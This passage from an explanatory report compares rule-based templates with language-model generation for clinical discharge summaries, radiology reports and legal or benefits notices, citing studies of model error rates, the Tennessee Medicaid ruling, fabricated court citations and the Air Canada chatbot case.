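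Error rates look much worse when counted per document. Doctors rated 356 AI-drafted visit notes for *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. They found omissions in 18 per cent and hallucinations in 11.5 per cent, according to *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, and 5.3 per cent contained an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected. In the worked example of the comparison formula, 0.05 per cent of the model's texts contained a severe error, about a hundredth of the rate in those notes. The sample may not be typical, and newer AI scribes may do better than this one, which dates from the summer of 2024.

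*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison with doctors. It covered 292 patients from 16 departments of one Dutch hospital. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, summarised each stay, and two clinicians rated its summary and the doctor's without knowing which was which.

| | Doctor | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
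| Completeness, median out of 5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Correctness, median out of 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness, median out of 5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Total, median out of 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Summaries that both clinicians trusted | 95.5% | 85.3% |

Although the totals are equal, at least one clinician distrusted 43 of the model's summaries, compared with 13 of the doctors', and nine of the 43 were rejected outright. When another doctor will act on the text, the last row is a better guide than the average. The tool also failed to produce a summary for six other patients, about 2 per cent of the 300 who qualified, and those cases would have needed a fallback.

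The model received lab results, vital signs and scan findings only if a doctor or nurse had mentioned them in a note, because the hospital's tool did not supply them as data. Software could have printed these values directly, without relying on the model to find them.

*Automated generation of discharge summaries* reports an average of 2.84 mistakes per summary across 25 generated summaries in German. In a third of them the patient's age was wrong, because the model had to work it out from the date of birth and the discharge date. Ordinary code should do that calculation instead.

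In *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality* (2026), discharge reports written by GPT-5.2 scored significantly higher than those written by people, whichever of three prompts the model was given. The reports covered 20 rehabilitation patients, many of whom had been in hospital for a long time. Two specialists rated the reports on structure, clinical coherence, completeness and readability, without knowing who had written each one.

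Factual accuracy was not one of the four criteria. A report can be well organised and easy to read but give the wrong dose, and a specialist who rates only its coherence may have no reason to check the dose. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* mentions another study of rehabilitation summaries, in which the median writing time fell from 23 to 10 minutes. A hospital that saw only that result would be misled, because 9 of the 11 summaries picked for a safety check contained at least one error that a therapist had to verify.

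Scoring each field separately is more informative than scoring the summary as a whole. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* does this for neonatal summaries and sorts the errors into omissions, unsupported assertions and contradictions. A hospital can then see, for example, that a model is safe enough for the feeding history but not for the drug doses.

### Templates made from old radiology reports

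Radiologists have used standard templates for years. PI-RADS, for example, sets the terms and categories for reporting prostate scans. Expert committees write these templates, which takes a lot of work, and the templates differ between institutions and fall behind changes in practice.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPLAR*, had language models derive the template from a large collection of existing reports. The method has four main steps:

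1. A model splits each report by body region and extracts the individual findings.
2. Software groups similar findings, and each group becomes a slot with a name, a type and a list of possible values. Slots with too little support are dropped.
3. A model arranges the slots by anatomy, corrects inconsistent units and names, and searches the medical literature for definitions and thresholds.
4. The system fills in the template for some sample reports and looks for slots where detail keeps getting lost.

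The last step in Hu and colleagues' system addresses a familiar complaint about structured reports, that they lose detail. If a slot for a lesion accepts only "present" or "absent", "a 2.1-cm spiculated lesion in the right upper lobe" becomes "present". The reader loses the size, the location and the spiky outline, which can be a sign of cancer. When the system finds a slot like this, it adds an instruction to keep those details.

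On two collections of reports, the finished templates scored 0.89 and 0.88 for coverage, the share of the reports' content that had a place in the template. More than a tenth of the content therefore still had no place in them. The best earlier method scored 0.84 and 0.85. A model given only the filled-in template and general links between findings and diagnoses reached the original report's main diagnosis in 73 per cent of cases in one collection and 66 per cent in the other. The model itself caused some of those failures, but the figures are too low for the template to replace the radiologist's text. A free-text field next to the slots would keep the content that doesn't fit in them.

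Drafting a template this way is still a good use of a model, because radiologists can correct the draft before anyone uses it.

### Template collapse

A model that writes radiology reports directly from scans can sound like a template without working like one. Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) call this "template collapse" in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*. They tested four models on chest CT scans from a collection of 25,678 scans with reports. The models wrote fluently but kept returning to a few standard reports that described most things as normal.

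F1 measures how well a system detects findings. It combines the share of reported findings that are real with the share of real findings that are reported, and a perfect system scores 1. In the table, "rare" and "common" refer to the least and most frequent quarters of the 18 findings tested. BLEU measures how closely the wording matches the radiologist's.

| System | BLEU | F1 | Rare findings reported | Common findings reported |
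|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-CHAT | 0.277 | 0.189 | 3.5% | 20.7% |
| Reg2Rg | 0.275 | 0.185 | 8.8% | 19.5% |
| SAMF | 0.269 | 0.097 | 0% | 18.7% |
| HULU-Med | 0.239 | 0.194 | 5.8% | 30.0% |
| CLarGen | 0.208 | 0.486 | 62.8% | 62.2% |

SAMF missed every rare finding, but its wording was closer to the radiologists' than the wording of CLarGen, which found the most. Most scans show few of the 18 findings, so a model can match most of a typical report by repeating the usual sentences for normal results. Training a model to predict the next word encourages this, especially when there are few examples of disease.

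CLarGen, Maye-Lasserre and colleagues' own system, separates detection from writing, as a rule-based system does. One part estimates the probability of each of the 18 findings. Another retrieves five old reports with similar findings. A medical language model, which has had no further training on these reports, then writes the text from the list of findings and the retrieved reports.

CLarGen still isn't reliable enough to work alone. Averaged across types of finding, only about 40 per cent of the findings it reported were real, and it missed more than a third of the real ones. But its errors are easier to investigate. If a report leaves out a nodule, a developer can check whether the detector missed it or the text generator omitted it.

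### Why standard wording from a model guarantees nothing

A properly built template prints "There is no fluid around the heart" only if a field records that a radiologist looked for fluid and found none. A model may write the same sentence because it appears in most of the reports it was trained on, and the reader can't tell which happened.

If 2 per cent of patients have fluid around the heart, a model that always writes that there is none will be right 98 per cent of the time and will miss every patient who has it. Approving the wording in advance doesn't help, because the wording is fine. A template's guarantee comes from the condition that must hold before software prints the sentence, and the model has no such condition. Constrained decoding doesn't add one if the grammar only lists the approved sentences, because the output is never checked against the scan.

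The word "template" can also be confusing. In the London discharge system, it means structured instructions in GPT-4's prompt. These may make the summaries more uniform, but GPT-4 still writes every word and can depart from the instructions.

Real templates can have the same fault if they are badly built. If the form starts with every organ marked "normal" and the radiologist has to change the exceptions, any abnormality they forget to enter becomes a false statement in approved wording. Each field should instead start as "not assessed" and print that way if nobody changes it. Similarly, a blank allergy field means "not recorded" rather than "none known".

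To check whether a model's sentences reporting normal results reflect the patient's condition, a team can test it only on patients who have the abnormality and count how often the sentence ruling it out still appears. An overall accuracy figure would hide these errors.

### What health regulators require

Regulators first have to decide whether a tool that writes notes is a medical device, and they may reach different answers for similar tools. Mehri and colleagues state that the Dutch hospital's tool is not a medical device under current European rules, because it supports documentation and does not decide on diagnosis or treatment. NHS England was stricter in its April 2025 guidance on AI scribes. It considered software that transcribes speech and then summarises it with generative AI likely to be a medical device, and software that only transcribes unlikely to be one, because users can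 easily check a transcript.

The evidence better supports the stricter view. The next doctor may change a drug because of a discharge summary, even if the tool's developer intended the summary only as paperwork, and omissions are hard to spot without checking the notes. A template that copies results from named fields is closer to the transcript, because anyone can compare its output with those fields.

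A hospital has to manage the tool's risks whatever its legal status. In England, the national standard that supplies the harm grades used in the requirements stage applies to health software generally. The Dutch hospital requires clinicians to review and edit each draft in routine use. This rule is necessary, but it is a weak safeguard because reviewers often miss errors in fluent drafts.

The hospital also had little control over the product, because the supplier of its records system chose and maintained the model, and the prompt is a trade secret. A hospital in that position can't prevent an update, so its contract should require notice of every change to the model or prompt, with time to repeat the tests.

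### One discharge summary, four methods

Suppose the patient with the potassium of 6.8 recovers and goes home. An invented summary could look like this:

> The kidney team stopped ramipril 5 mg once daily because it may have raised the patient's potassium (note of 3 March). The highest potassium was 7.0 mmol/L, and it was 4.9 mmol/L at discharge (normal range 3.5–5.3). The patient must not take ramipril and needs a blood test on 12 March. They should call 999 if they feel faint or their heartbeat is irregular.

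Each part comes from a different source and needs a different method:

| Part | Source | Method | If something is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication list | Prescribing record | Template | Print "not recorded" and call a pharmacist |
| Results | Laboratory and radiology systems | Template for values, exact copy of the radiologist's conclusion | Print "result awaited", with the name of the person who will follow it up |
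| Narrative | Notes, letters and the doctor's memory | A model drafts, and a doctor edits and approves | The doctor writes it |
| Patient instructions | Approved advice, prescriptions and appointments | Template | A clinician writes them |

**The medication list** should never pass through a model. Software can compare the drugs on admission with those at discharge and sort them into started, changed, stopped and continued. The admission list is the weak point, as it often comes from a conversation with the patient. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that could see as well as hear recorded 46 of 2,160 details wrongly in simulated interviews. Most of the errors were not omissions. The scribe replaced one of the two drugs in a combined tablet with another, wrote 160 mg for 145 mg, and recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known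 allergies. That 2 per cent error rate is too high for a medication list. A pharmacist should pick each drug and strength from a coded list, and the scribe's version can serve as a second record for comparison.

**Results** need rules for selection as well as a template, because a long stay can produce thousands of values. In the example, the rule prints both the highest and the latest potassium, so the reader can see that the problem was serious and has passed. The latest value alone would be accurate but would hide the reason for the blood test. The BabyTalk trials showed that people who know the ward should test such rules, because a value that is usually unimportant may matter for one patient. For scans, if software quotes the report exactly, a model can't turn "no definite fracture" into "no fracture".

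**The narrative** is the only part that really needs a model. Even here, software can insert the names, doses and dates, and each sentence can link to its source note. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, reports that approval rates were highest for notes that clinicians and AI had drafted together. The doctor also has to supply any reasons missing from the notes. If the notes don't explain why ramipril was stopped, the draft should leave a visible gap, because a model could easily fill in a plausible reason based on the drug's side effects. That reason would probably be right, but the next doctor would assume it came from the kidney team.

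The other three parts can be sent before the narrative is ready. Of the 1,065 patients who left the Dutch hospital during the study week, only 300 had a finished letter from a doctor that met the study's first requirement, though some of the others may have got one later. A family doctor who has the medication list and the blood test date can start work without the narrative, so rejecting a doubtful draft does less harm.

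**Patient instructions** suit templates, as tornado warnings do, because the reader can't check them and may act on them at once. Patients can help write the wording. *Better Use of Data to improve parent Satisfaction (BUDS)* describes a daily sheet about each baby in neonatal care, designed by researchers and parents at a London hospital. Software fills the sheet with data from the baby's record, and parents helped develop the explanations of medical terms. During the pilot, parents became more satisfied with written information but less satisfied with how often nurses updated them, so a sheet like this should not replace conversation.

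A model can help draft such wording. *For the record* cites evidence that AI-written plain-language summaries helped eye patients understand their care. It also cites a test in which AI-written advice for dental patients after surgery scored only about 66 per cent for the validity of its content. Clinicians can correct a draft before any patient sees it. If a model wrote new instructions for every patient, a missing "not" in "do not take ramipril" could put someone back in hospital.

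## Legal notices

A legal notice can fail even when its reader understands it, because its legal effect may depend on its exact contents, wording and timing. In California, for example, a landlord who wants to evict a tenant for unpaid rent must first send a notice that states the amount owed. If that amount is too high, a court will normally refuse the eviction. A US homeowner who refinances with a new lender usually has three business days to cancel, but may have up to three years if the lender never gives proper notice of that right.

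A language model could write a friendlier version of either notice that readers would find clearer and a court might reject.

### How the law controls the wording

US law, for example, controls different parts of a credit refusal notice in different ways. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, normally requires a lender to notify an applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application.

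| Part of the notice | What the law controls |
|---|---|
| Anti-discrimination paragraph | The regulation supplies the text, and the lender's version must be substantially similar |
| Overall form | Official sample forms are optional, but a lender that uses one properly meets the notice requirement |
| Reasons for the refusal | The lender chooses the words, but the reasons must be specific and true |

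The anti-discrimination paragraph lists the grounds on which lenders may not discriminate, such as race, religion and marital status. It has one slot, for the name and address of the agency that oversees the lender. If a model rewrote it as "We treat all applicants fairly", the notice would omit both the list and the address for complaints.

The sample forms are in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. The best-known form lists 23 reasons a lender can tick, such as "Length of employment", and has a blank line for any other reason (National Law Review, *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). A lender may write its own notice instead, but it gives up the protection of the official form and has to defend its own wording.

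Neither approach removes the duty to give the real reasons for denying credit. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). Stating that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or scored too low is not enough.

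### Finding the real reasons

Before software can write the reasons for a refusal, the lender has to work out what they were. In an invented example, the lender scores applicants on four factors and refuses anyone with fewer than 130 points.

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent cash withdrawals | 10 | 38 | 40 |
| Debts compared with income | 22 | 32 | 55 |
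| Recent applications for credit | 16 | 33 | 36 |
| Length of employment | 27 | 29 | 31 |
| Total | 75 | 132 | 162 |

The official commentary on the regulation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, accepts two ways of choosing the main reasons, and they give different lists for this applicant. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who just passed, which puts cash withdrawals first (a gap of 28 points) and recent applications second (17). Or the lender can compare the applicant with everyone who applied, which puts debts first (33) and cash withdrawals second (30). The commentary also allows other methods with substantially similar results.

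The commentary advises against giving more than four reasons. A lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, but it must name the real factor, such as the age of a car, even if the link to creditworthiness is unclear.

A machine-learning model may not assign points to each factor, because the effect of one factor can depend on the others. The lender then has to estimate how much each factor contributed, for example by changing one at a time and recalculating the score. Different estimates can rank the factors differently, so the lender should test them before deciding how to word the notice.

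A language model can't supply the missing reason. Given only the application and the word "refused", it would probably invent a plausible one, such as a low income, just as it might invent a reason for stopping ramipril.

### A notice that is auditable and wrong

None of the 23 reasons on the sample form mentions cash withdrawals. A developer who has to match every code from the scoring system to a line on the form might choose "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" for a code about cash withdrawals.

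An auditor can trace the notice, replay it and find a lawyer's approval of its wording, but the reason it gives is false. The applicant, and every other applicant given the same code, may spend months trying to earn more when making fewer cash withdrawals would have helped.

Under Appendix C, if the listed reasons are not the real ones, a lender does not comply "by simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". For example, a lender that counts references from banks but ignores those from finance companies should write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would mislead an applicant who had supplied plenty from finance companies.

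Constrained decoding would make the same mistake if its grammar contained only the 23 reasons. A better remedy is to write a separate approved sentence for each reason code. The appendix permits this, since it tells lenders to add reasons they commonly use. The software should not produce a notice if a code has no sentence. Before any change to the scoring model goes live, someone should compare the new codes with the approved sentences.

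### Which guidance still applies

The CFPB issued two circulars about refusals by algorithm, and it has withdrawn both. The regulation itself remains.

| Document | Main point | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Reasons must be specific, principal and accurate | In force |
| Appendix C | Ticking the nearest reason is not enough | In force |
| Circular 2022-03 | The duty also covers complex algorithms | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
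| Circular 2023-03 | Lenders may not rely on sample reasons that are not the real ones | Withdrawn in May 2025 |

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) was the more practical of the two. It said that a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of their spending would probably need to give a more detailed reason than "purchasing history".

In its withdrawal notice (Federal Register, 2025), the CFPB gave general reasons that applied to dozens of documents. It wanted to reduce compliance burdens and enforcement, and it left open the possibility of restoring some guidance. It did not argue that a false reason was now acceptable. Circulars do not create legal duties (CFPB, *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars*), so withdrawing them could not remove the duty in the regulation.

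The CFPB also amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, to the rules on disparate impact (policies that harm one group more without openly discriminating), the discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose credit programmes. None of them changes the content of refusal notices, and the warning about the nearest reason was still in the regulation in August 2026.

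*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade column, describes a new "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026. The circular's supposed content closely matches that of the withdrawn 2022 circular, so a lender should find the official document before citing it. The regulation already requires true reasons, so the design of the notice doesn't depend on whether the new circular exists.

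A lender that cares less about accuracy because it expects less enforcement would be taking a risk. Other federal regulators, states and, under some laws, private individuals can also enforce consumer finance law.

### Tennessee's Medicaid notices

A false statement in a benefits notice can cause someone to lose their health care. In Tennessee, TennCare runs Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The consulting firm Deloitte operates an automated system that helps decide who is eligible and generates the notices. Federal rules normally require a state to send a notice at least ten days before it ends someone's cover, giving the reasons and explaining how to get a hearing.

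On 26 August 2024 a federal court ruled that TennCare had violated the constitutional right to due process, the Medicaid Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The National Health Law Program's *AMC Case Explainer* (2024) groups the findings under termination notices, the handling of hearings, and the failure to screen people accurately for cover based on disability. Selendy Gay (2024), one of the law firms that brought the case, says it was on behalf of more than 100,000 people who had lost cover. The judge wrote that disadvantaged people in Tennessee "should not require luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get the benefits they are due, as the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Federal Judge in Tennessee Sides with Individuals Terminated from Medicaid* (2024) reports.

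Two issues in the case are especially relevant to templates. One was whether the state considered every category of eligibility before ending cover. The other was whether its notices misled people into thinking it had considered every category, every programme rule and all the facts. The enrollees won on both at least in part, according to the Tennessee Justice Center, which represented them.

Someone who loses cover under one category may still qualify under another, such as disability. Wrongly telling that person that the state has already checked every category is a severe error, because it gives the one reader who could catch the mistake little reason to appeal.

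To prevent this, a template must print the reassurance only when the record contains a completed check for every category. Otherwise it should list the categories the system checked and ask about the rest, for example, "We did not check whether you qualify because of a disability. Tell us if you have one." A more accurate notice would have shown people what to dispute, though it would not have corrected the eligibility decisions.

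A language model would not have solved the problem either, because it cannot identify which checks the system skipped if the record contains only "not eligible". The court also found fault with the hearings, so the state could not rely on appeals to catch errors in the notices. The enrollees asked the court to restore cover to everyone still without it until the state had properly reassessed them, which shows how expensive such an error can be to undo.

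### Invented citations

The best-known failures of free generation in law are in court filings. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US case from 2023, lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Charlotin, had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people who represent themselves. A separate UK list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

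The number of new cases has fallen during 2026:

| Quarter of 2026 | New cases |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, to 23 November | 117 |

Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and doesn't consider the total very large. That seems reasonable, since use has been growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier.

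The count doesn't give an error rate, though, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. The count also depends on what courts notice. Anyone can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist, but Hicks also describes arguments that hurt the client, which are much harder to spot. Fewer invented cases therefore don't prove that the rest of the text has improved as much.

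Giving the model real sources helps but does not guarantee accuracy. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. Current tools may do better.

Legal notices are less protected against errors than court filings, which go to an opponent with a reason to check them and a judge who can punish mistakes. A notice often goes to someone without a lawyer, who may accept an invented rule or a wrong deadline. Software should therefore copy the citations in notices from an approved list instead of having a model generate them.

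### The Air Canada chatbot

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, but its answer linked to a page explaining that the airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, and the airline refused his application.

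In 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The airline had in effect argued that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

The ruling is weak evidence about language models, because the conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT was released and the airline didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked. It is better evidence about who is liable for a wrong explanation. An organisation that adds a chatbot or a generated summary to its notices can't count on a link to the official text to protect it.

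### Document assembly

Lawyers have long used document assembly software, which asks questions and builds a document from the answers. Docassemble, a free program created by the lawyer Jonathan Pyle, is one example. A tenant who needs to write to a landlord about repairs might use it like this:

1. A lawyer has already written the letter as a template, with slots, conditions and a question for each slot.
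2. The software starts to build the letter and stops at the first slot without a value.
3. It asks the tenant the question that fills the slot, and repeats this for the next one.
4. It skips any question that an earlier answer has made irrelevant.
5. When it has every value it needs, it produces the letter.

When a rule-based system generates a legal notice from a person's answers, the main risk is that those answers are wrong. A tenant who doesn't know whether the lease is "periodic" or "fixed-term" may guess, and a letter based on a wrong guess will look as official as a correct one.

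Language models can help with two parts of this process, one of which is writing the interview. In 2023, Steenhuis, Colarusso and Willey of Suffolk University Law School tried several ways of doing this with Docassemble. In one, GPT-3 wrote questions during the conversation. In another, GPT-4 Turbo drafted the questions in advance and a person reviewed them. The researchers preferred a hybrid with human review.

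A model can also help interpret the tenant's answers. A tenant could write, "The boiler broke on the 3rd and I told him the same day", and the model could propose values for the fault, the date and the notice given. The software should then ask the tenant to check and confirm each value. The model may still choose the wrong month, but the tenant is well placed to notice, and the model has no effect on the wording of the letter.

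### A method for each part

| Part | Method | Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory text | Canned text, with slots only where the law allows them | Software compares it with the approved text, and a lawyer reviews it when the law changes | Hold the notice and call a lawyer |
| Individual reasons | A rule selects an approved sentence for each reason code | Every code has its own sentence, and staff trace a sample back to the original decisions | A person finds and writes the reason |
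| Deadline and appeal rights | Template, with dates calculated by code | Tests cover weekends, holidays and late posting | A person sets the date before the notice goes out |
| Plain-language explanation | A model drafts a version for each reason in advance, and a lawyer approves it | Readers can answer questions about what to do next | Send the formal notice without it |

**Statutory text** leaves a model nothing useful to do, and the main danger is wording that has gone out of date.

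**Individual reasons** need the most work, mostly in making the decision rather than writing it up. Some benefits decisions depend on a caseworker's judgment. A model can tidy the caseworker's explanation, but the caseworker should approve the result, and software should lock the names, dates and amounts.

Deadlines affect the fallback to human review as well as the text. A lender that receives a complete application on 3 November has 30 days, until 3 December, to notify the applicant, so a doubtful case should reach a person well before then. Regulation B also provides a minimal safe text, for which the CFPB publishes a sample form. This notice can leave out the reasons if it tells the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. The lender must then reply within 30 days of the request. This gives staff time to add a missing sentence, but a lender that can't explain its decision at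 all should not have refused the application.

A model helps most with the plain-language explanation, because statutory wording can be hard to read. A lender with 40 reason codes needs only 40 explanations, so people can check them all before the lender sends any. To test them, a team can show readers the whole notice and ask what the organisation decided, why, what they can do about it and by when. If readers of the plain version understand more but miss the appeal deadline more often, the team should rewrite it.
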